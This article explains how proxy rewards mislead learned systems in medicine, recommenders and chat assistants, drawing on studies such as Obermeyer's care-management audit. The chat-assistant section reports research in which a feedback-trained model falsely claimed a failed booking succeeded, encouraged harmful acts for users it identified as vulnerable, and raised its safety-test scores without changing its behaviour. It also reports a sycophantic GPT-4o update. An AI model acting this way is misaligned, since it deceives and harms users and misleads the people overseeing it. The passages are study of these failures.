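Scoring absurd policies is an easy way to test any evaluation. If random doses or the maximum dose for everyone scores higher than the doctors' practice, either the estimate or the reward is wrong. The result alone doesn't show which, although a disagreement between estimators, like the one over the maximum dose, points to the estimate. Passing the test proves little, because a reward that favours slightly excessive doses may still rank absurd policies below the doctors' practice.

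Designers can also train policies on deliberately wrong rewards, such as zeros or random numbers, as in the earlier experiments with simulated robots. If these policies do as well on survival as the policy trained on the intended reward, the good result comes from the log and the algorithm's caution, not from the reward. If they do better, the intended reward is probably making the policy worse. But a hospital would have to estimate survival from the log.

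Clinicians can recognise recommendations that make no medical sense, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated. Comparing a policy with normal practice can also reveal mistakes in how the designers set up the problem. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy to decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. The policy had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. Reviewers are less likely to notice a harm that takes months to appear, or one that their own practice also causes. For example, a cardiologist reviewing the arrhythmia drugs would have seen the extra heartbeats disappear, as intended.

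In silent running, the software makes recommendations for current patients, but the doctors don't see the recommendations. This shows whether the software works with live data, how often it disagrees with the doctors, and whether its recommendations change as the patients do. The hospital can also start recording what the old log left out, such as the reasons for a dose or how patients are doing a year later. But the doctors still choose every patient's treatment, so silent running produces another log of the doctors' decisions. It doesn't show what would have happened to a patient if the doctor had followed the software's recommendation instead.

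A randomised trial removes confounding by giving comparable patients different policies. It can expose a wrong reward only if it measures something closer to the true goal and follows patients for long enough. Its result also applies only to the hospitals and period of the trial. Gottesman and colleagues warn in their guidelines that a policy may not work well in another hospital, or in the same one a year later if standards of treatment have changed.

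## What harm have proxy targets done in deployed health systems?

The learned sepsis policies never treated anyone, but hospitals and insurers already use other software to decide who gets care. Most of it predicts one number for each patient, such as next year's medical costs or the chance of surviving six months, rather than using reinforcement learning. Staff then give a scarce resource to the patients on one side of a cut-off. Developers call the predicted quantity the label.

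A ranking with a cut-off is a policy, so it has the same proxy problem. If a programme has room for 3% of patients, enrolling the 3% with the highest predicted costs maximises the total predicted cost of those enrolled, which makes the label, cost, a proxy reward. If the most expensive patients are not the ones who most need help, predicting cost more accurately will only direct help to the wrong people more consistently.

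### Who gets extra help

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had access to its inputs, label and scores, which most outside researchers lack.

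The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked primary-care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

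Obermeyer and colleagues measured need by counting active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a correction that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity but doesn't predict what a better algorithm would select, because the swaps went in only one direction and relied on patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance.

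Sicker patients missed out on help that healthier ones received. The study did not track how many of those who missed out became more ill or died as a result.

### An accurate prediction of cost

The algorithm was trained to predict cost, and by that measure it treated Black and white patients alike. At the median score, Black patients later incurred $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

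The disparity in health arose because cost reflects access to care as well as illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other possible causes: transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

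Suppose each chronic condition costs $10,000 a year in patients with easy access to care and $7,500 in patients with poor access. A patient with four conditions and easy access will cost $40,000, while one with five conditions and poor access will cost $37,500. Even a perfect forecast of cost, with no estimation gap, ranks the healthier patient first, so the error comes entirely from the proxy gap.

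Giving the software more information can make its ranking worse. If half the patients have poor access to care and the software uses only the number of conditions, it predicts $8,750 per condition and correctly ranks the sicker patient first. If the developers add a patient's distance to the nearest clinic, and this reveals who has poor access, the cost predictions become more accurate but the order reverses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the care-management case to study the choice of inputs. It argues that extra data can hurt when labels are biased, contrary to what developers often assume.

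### Changing the label

Predicting cost had some justification. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that one aim of these programmes is to save money, and that patients with the highest future costs could plausibly benefit most. The rest of the industry also predicted cost, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading algorithms by how well they did so. But the evidence suggests that the programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency care, and they increase spending on primary care.

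The team therefore trained three new algorithms on the same data, each with a different label. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest in records set aside for testing. Black patients made up 11.9% of the whole sample.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
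|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. With the same number of places, the group also accounted for about 40% more of the population's chronic conditions. The cost label had therefore made the selection both less useful and less fair.

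Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the researchers tested this difference and found that it could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new label made the scores match illness more closely, but the study ended before anyone could show that it had improved patients' health.

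### Illnesses that nobody recorded

A label based on illness can be no more accurate than the records of illness behind it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health records measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that algorithms trained on them can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

A stroke, for example, usually enters the record only if the patient seeks care and a doctor orders the right test. If the test always works,

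$$P(\text{recorded}) = P(\text{stroke}) \times P(\text{seeks care} \mid \text{stroke}) \times P(\text{tested} \mid \text{stroke, seeks care})$$

Suppose 100 people have strokes in each of two groups of 10,000. In the first group, 90% of those affected seek care and doctors test 90% of those who do, so 81 strokes are recorded. In the second group, the figures are 70% and 60%, so 42 are recorded. An algorithm trained on the records would estimate that the first group has almost twice the risk.

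*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon-cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury predicted strokes. These are signs that someone uses a lot of health care, and people who do are more likely to have a stroke diagnosed.

In Florida emergency departments, doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in other patients, according to a draft by Philip and Ozkaya (2024), *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*. Most of the difference arose because doctors tested Black patients less often. The missed cases could be detected because later evidence often reveals a stroke that the first doctor did not recognise.

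Mullainathan and Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used later outcomes in a similar way to study heart attacks. They trained an algorithm on emergency patients who had been tested and looked for cases where its predicted risk disagreed with the doctor's decision to test. Because doctors see things that the records omit, the algorithm could be wrong in these cases. They therefore checked the test results of tested patients and looked for later signs of a missed heart attack in untested ones. They found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and failed to test others whose risk was predictably high.

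Even "heart attack" has no single column in a hospital database. In the talk *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer asks whether the label should be a blood test for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, or a particular change in the heart's electrical trace. Kidney disease and other conditions can also raise troponin, so an algorithm trained to predict it would partly be predicting those conditions.

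The care-management study has the same weakness, because its count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses. If doctors diagnose Black patients less often, the true difference in illness is larger than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions, and an algorithm trained on recorded conditions would still underestimate Black patients' needs. The study's blood-pressure readings and laboratory results depend less on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

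### Accurate predictions that worsen treatment

A predictor can do harm even when its label is an outcome that matters to patients and the records are correct. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to reduce its use of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing, and treats only patients with a good chance of surviving that long. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

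Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat them all.

| Tumour growth | Survival when all received treatment | Survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (still treated) | 70% | 70% |
| Fast (no longer treated) | 50% | 30% |

The new rule causes 20 more deaths, yet the model seems to improve. Its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with poor predictions now do even worse. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half.

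Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups whose proportions stay the same. The old policy treated either everyone or nobody, and the new one treats only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. If treatment makes the outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC cannot fall after the hospital starts using the model. The new policy does harm if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits from it or gives it to a group that is harmed by it. Patients are therefore harmed without any fall in the AUC when everyone used to receive a helpful treatment and the hospital now reserves it for those with good prospects. This result holds regardless of the model's accuracy on old records.

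In this setting, a change in AUC can be good or bad news, depending on the old policy and on who now gets treatment:

| New rule | Nobody had treatment before | Everybody had treatment before |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with good prospects | Rise: benefit; fall: harm | Rise: harm; fall: benefit |
| Treat patients at high risk | Rise: harm; fall: benefit | Rise: benefit; fall: harm |

For example, suppose 20% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients have heart attacks, and a new drug halves the risk. If only the high-risk patients take it, both groups end up at 10%, and the AUC falls to 0.5, no better than a coin toss. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing half of the heart attacks in the high-risk group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest considering this possibility when a deployed model seems inaccurate, as a widely used sepsis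 model did in a study by Wong and colleagues. But the model may also work badly in new hospitals.

Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients with a predicted survival of 70% do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 30% now do, so the check would reveal a problem. If the hospital responded by retraining the model on recent records, however, the new model would correctly predict 30% and the hospital would keep withholding the treatment.

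The evidence for this kind of harm comes from theory and simulation, not patient data. In the simulations, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC, and harm could occur even when treatment did not work much better in one group than in the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment, as a real example of the practice. They do not claim that it has harmed anyone.

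The hospital needs to predict benefit, the difference between a patient's outcome with and without treatment. Predicted survival is a proxy for that difference. Care-management programmes use a similar proxy when they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Estimating benefit from old records reintroduces confounding, as with the pneumonia patients whose asthma seemed to protect them.

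### What an audit adds

An audit of a deployed system examines the scores that patients actually received and the decisions that followed, so it doesn't depend on the few patients whose treatment happened to match a new policy. Obermeyer and colleagues could use nearly 50,000 patients because they only asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. If $R$ is the score and $H$ is a measure of health, an unbiased score satisfies

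$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The algorithm roughly passed this test when the researchers used cost in place of $H$. It failed only when they used illness, which its developers had not trained it to predict. Testing its cost predictions on new patients or in another hospital would have given the same false reassurance.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, contrasts this with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. The oximeters had the right target but were less accurate for Black patients, probably because the developers had calibrated them mostly on white patients. A routine comparison of accuracy between groups can detect that kind of error. Finding a wrong target can't be automated, so someone has to decide what the algorithm should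 predict and compare its scores with that. In the *Playbook*'s worked example, the manager in charge of a "risk engine" doesn't know which variable it predicts, and the auditor finds the answer in the developer's promotional material.

The guide, which draws on work with dozens of organisations, reports that choosing the wrong target is far more common than predicting the right one badly. These organisations are not a random sample, so the finding may not apply to health care as a whole. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for biased results.

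Audits also have to account for the system's own effects. If a care programme greatly improves the health of patients with high scores, those patients may look as if they never needed it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several tests to rule out a large effect of this kind on their health measures.

An audit can show that help went to the wrong patients, but not how much the right ones would have gained from it. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model doesn't show this either, since other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives only some doctors or care teams, chosen at random, access to the model. The difference in patient outcomes between the two groups is the effect of having access to the model, even if doctors sometimes ignore its advice.

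## What happens when systems learn from clicks, viewing time and ratings?

An online platform can show a new ranking to a random sample of its users and have results within days. It also collects new logs every day, so it can correct many of its mistakes about what people will click on. But platforms usually both train and test their rankings on engagement, which includes clicks, viewing time, likes and other recorded reactions. If engagement is a poor measure of what users want, a ranking can pass these tests and still serve users badly.

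### How a ranking shapes the next log

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the recommender behind one of China's largest short-video platforms. When a user opens the app, the software narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates. It predicts how long she would watch each one and whether she would like or share it, and combines the predictions into a score:

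$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,\hat y_k$$

Here $\hat y_k$ is the predicted amount of reaction $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The user then gets the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores. The company chooses the weights to suit its business goals, which amounts to choosing the proxy reward. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten such predictions, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

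The average user of the video platform receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. The platform logs their reactions, and the next model trains on them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this as a loop in which behaviour produces data, the data shapes the algorithm, the algorithm affects what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour. The log contains no reactions to videos that the old ranking never showed.

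On a page that lists several items, people also click more on whatever is at the top. Suppose 80% of visitors notice the first item and 40% notice the second:

| Item | Place | Clicks among visitors who notice it | Click rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 10% | 8% |
| B | Second | 15% | 6% |

A model that ignores position will keep A at the top, and the next log will make that choice look correct. If the platform swaps the two items for a random sample of visitors, it can work out how often people notice each position. Dividing the logged click rates by those frequencies, 0.8 and 0.4, gives 10% for A and 15% for B, so B moves to the top. This corrects an estimation error, as with the confounded recommender logs described earlier, and it will increase clicks whether or not clicks are a good target.

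The loop can also make items popular by chance. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman summarises, people chose among songs by unknown artists, listed in order of earlier downloads. A few songs received most of the downloads, and different songs became hits in identical versions of the experiment. Song quality, measured in a control group, poorly predicted which songs succeeded.

Recommenders are especially likely to miss unusual tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) shows in a model that a recommender with little room to explore may learn only the majority's tastes and recommend popular items to everyone. Some users try to correct this. In a survey of 100 people, 32 said they had deliberately reacted to content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. A recommender that keeps retraining also learns from these attempts.

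### What a platform's own experiments miss

An A/B test, like a randomised trial in medicine, can expose a wrong reward only if it also measures something closer to the true goal. In 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by watch time instead of clicks, because ranking by clicks had favoured videos with misleading titles and thumbnails. By the company's account, views immediately fell by 20%. A test scored on views would have rejected the change and one scored on watch time could have approved it, but neither would have measured whether people were glad to have watched.

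Tests can also mislead if they measure only the users who stay. Suppose a new ranking drives away 100 of 1,000 users, and the other 900 watch for 65 minutes a day instead of 60. Average viewing among active users rises, but total viewing falls from 60,000 minutes a day to 58,500. The company can avoid this mistake by counting everyone who received the new ranking, including those who left. But the test still won't capture departures after it ends, and it excludes people who gave up on the platform before it began.

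An A/B test also assumes that one user's ranking does not affect other users. But both groups often share a model, so clicks from users with the new ranking can change what the other group sees. Creators may also make more of what the new ranking promotes, which users in both groups then see. Milli and colleagues add that people tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown them, so over time the ranking changes even a feed that contains only posts from accounts the user follows.

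### Longer sessions and less satisfied users

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They leave out advertising revenue to find out whether engagement would still mislead a well-meaning company.

Each user in the model has both impulses and considered preferences. With probability $p$, an item appeals to her impulses and she goes on to the next one without deciding whether to stay. Otherwise she makes a considered choice. While she is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to her on average, and her interest continues after each one with probability $q$. The model also subtracts $W$ for each item, the value of what she could have done with the time.

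Her expected session length $T$ and utility $S$, if she visits, are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the user sees while she is still interested. The second covers the items she then sees on impulse, which lengthen the session without benefiting her. Before each visit she predicts her utility, and she stays away if the prediction is negative.

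Suppose $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and the platform can change only how strongly its content appeals to impulse:

| Impulsive appeal, $p$ | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (19 if she visited) | 0 (−4 if she visited) |

Each extra item lowers the user's utility by one unit, but the platform's logs show only longer sessions until she suddenly stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can raise only $p$, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

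Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If the platform improves its content so that $\bar v = 1.52$ and $q = 0.92$, with no impulsive appeal, sessions grow from 10 items to 12.5 and utility rises from 5 to 6.5. Raising $p$ to 0.71 also produces sessions of 12.5 items, but utility falls to 2.5. An A/B test that measures only session length cannot distinguish these two changes.

Content that appeals to impulse is often also more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by letting the value of each item rise with $p$. If it rises by 0.4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the user is best off at $p = 0.5$, with 11 items and a utility of 6. Engagement peaks at about $p = 0.9$, with nearly 19 items and a utility of zero. Raising engagement therefore helps the user at first and then does harm, as with the proxies in the earlier geometric argument.

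The exact zero depends on users being able to predict how much they will get out of a visit. Users who overestimate this may keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off, while users with better things to do will leave sooner. The model also assumes that past viewing does not change a user's tastes. It offers a reason why engagement and satisfaction might diverge, but no estimate of how much they do on any actual platform.

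### Why a click cannot measure enthusiasm

Engagement can be a poor target even when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose the option they value most. At each visit, the platform recommends two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth $(1-p)/p$ to a fraction $p$ of users and −1 to the rest. Choosing neither is worth 0, and all values vary randomly from visit to visit.

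If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them, but a fan's choice counts as only one click. With two popular items, users choose something on 84% of visits, so a niche item can raise a fan's rate by at most 16 percentage points. For everyone else, replacing one popular item with a niche one lowers the rate from 84% to 76%. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement never recommends niche items.

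They compare it with a policy that starts by recommending one popular item and one niche item. The policy switches to two popular items once a user's choices suggest she is less likely to be a fan of niche items than she seemed at the start. About nine in ten users who are not fans ignore the niche item on their first visit, and the policy then stops recommending it to them. The table shows the difference from recommending only popular items when fans are very rare.

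| Discount factor, $\delta$ | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that cares about future visits gives up very little engagement, because finding the fans of niche items reduces engagement mostly in the first few visits. The average gain of more than 50% goes almost entirely to these fans. It is this large because they are assumed to value niche items enormously. When 1% of users gain 99 units each, the average rises by about 1, from 1.86 when everyone sees only popular items.

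In this first analysis, Besbes and colleagues also assume that the platform knows how much fans value niche items. They later drop this assumption and simulate other distributions of taste. In many of these cases, starting with a mixture still raises utility substantially with almost no loss of engagement.

### Recommenders that change what people like

In both models, recommendations cannot change people's tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when they can. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the platform has more videos on one subject. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement can therefore increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The reward depends only on engagement, so a user whose tastes have changed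 completely counts as a success as long as she keeps watching.

Carroll and colleagues propose predicting such shifts before deployment. They train a model on logged recommendations and choices to infer how each user's tastes develop, and then simulate the same users with a new recommender. For comparison, they estimate how tastes would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The measure of unwanted influence is

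$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ describes the item chosen at time $t$, $u_t$ the user's tastes under the new recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ her tastes in the comparison. If a political video has a value of 0.9 for her now but would have had a value of 0.4 after random recommendations, it adds 0.5 to $D$.

In one simulation, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove different users' tastes towards a single point. A recommender that maximised only users' immediate reactions did the same to a lesser degree. On the overall measure, the reinforcement learning recommender scored 35% worse than this short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty on unwanted shifts in taste. The model learned from the log predicted the shifts almost as well as the simulation's true rules did.

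All of this evidence comes from simulations in which users followed a formula from earlier research. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no one had yet measured the extent of such influence in practice. On a real platform, the method would also have to extrapolate how people respond to sequences of recommendations that the log does not contain. Random recommendations are only a rough approximation of a safe baseline, because someone who develops a new interest through good recommendations might look manipulated.

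### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues compared users' engagement with their stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

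The table gives differences from the chronological feed in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings varied within that feed.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own out-group | −0.17 |
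| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier and more partisan tweets than a chronological feed of the accounts users followed. Users slightly preferred its selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. The gap between engagement and what users preferred was therefore much clearer for political tweets than for tweets in general.

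The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about the same in both feeds. Stated preferences are another proxy, and following them could leave people with a more one-sided view of politics. But the third feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with many more to choose from might get a different result.

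The audit captured one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. People's immediate ratings of hostile tweets also don't show that the tweets changed their views. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over up to three months. They also cite studies of YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that recommendations were not the only cause.

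Personalised ranking can also be useful. In a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, described by Uğurel and Yabe (2026) in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, consumers benefited substantially from personalised rankings compared with a single list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Economists usually estimate such benefits from what people choose, so this evidence is most convincing where people choose carefully.

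### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

A platform can change what it shows people without replacing the proxy. In spring 2022, the Chinese video platform ran a campaign to reduce unhealthy late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of these videos for a random 10% of users until each user had received one. Other users kept the ordinary ranking.

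Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 of the users, half of them from the campaign group. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in that group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, while the effect on total use faded after about six weeks. The campaign had no measurable effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking did not control.

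Only 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, they nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw one because of the campaign. The reminder was a video of under 30 seconds, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects seem unusually large for such a small change.

Their explanation is that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender, which still maximised engagement, used it to choose more engaging videos. The later feeds partly fit this account. For weeks afterwards, games, anime and celebrity entertainment made up a larger share of recommendations, and books and news a smaller share. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans had already been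 watching.

The experiment provides strong evidence that the campaign raised use, but weaker evidence about why. The platform randomised the reminders, but not what the recommender learned from them. Users who stayed up later during the campaign might also have kept up the habit. Luo and colleagues argue that habit alone would not have changed the mix of videos so systematically. They also tested for an advertising effect but could not fully exclude one. Their theory predicts the largest changes for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

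The study measured hours in the app, not sleep or well-being. Some users may have been glad to find better videos. But the platform had set out to reduce late-night use, which increased instead. The campaign would have looked like a success in a test that measured only engagement.

### Chat assistants and the thumbs-up button

Companies that run chat assistants also collect ratings from their users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

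The update had done well in offline tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, and it released the update. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers at the time. Since OpenAI made several changes at once, the case does not show how much the ratings alone contributed. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) takes OpenAI's withdrawals of flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not a rare exception.

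Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training against a learned reward model described earlier, can make a model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, but 30% of its top-scoring answers do. Training that favours the top scores will then push the rate of agreement above 20%, even though most top-scoring answers don't agree with the mistake.

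Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains directly on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings, repeating this until the ratings stopped improving.

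Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, users, who could not see the tool, gave poor ratings to answers that admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to provide it.

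In another version of the therapy experiment, most users gave high ratings only to sound advice. Even when 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, because a random sample of 100 users would include about two of these vulnerable users, and 13% of such samples would include none.

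The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

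These experiments show that such ratings can teach a model to manipulate people, but they don't measure how often real users give such ratings. The descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to identify than real vulnerable people would be. Williams and colleagues also call one of their four settings unrealistic. In that setting, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the same conversation.

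Later evidence suggests that user approval is not the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. In most cases it was already well established before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those increases were in one model, OLMo 3, whose scores are below (higher means more sycophantic).

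| Test of OLMo 3 | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters the user when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

On the opinion test, sycophancy increased most in the final stage, which rewarded answers whose correctness a program could check. On the advice test, most of the increase came when the model learned from example answers, before it had trained on anyone's preferences. Yang and colleagues did not study live ratings like those OpenAI used, so their results do not rule out OpenAI's explanation. But the results suggest that removing a thumbs-up reward would leave much of the sycophancy in place, because the model had already learned it from the developers' examples.

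## How can the proxy be chosen or corrected?

A company that stops using thumbs-up ratings as its reward, or a hospital that stops using blood pressure, still needs a replacement. Designers can look for a better proxy in past experiments or infer a reward from what people do and write. They can also plan for several possible rewards or give the policy fewer decisions to make. Each approach depends on an assumption that the log alone can't confirm.

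### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

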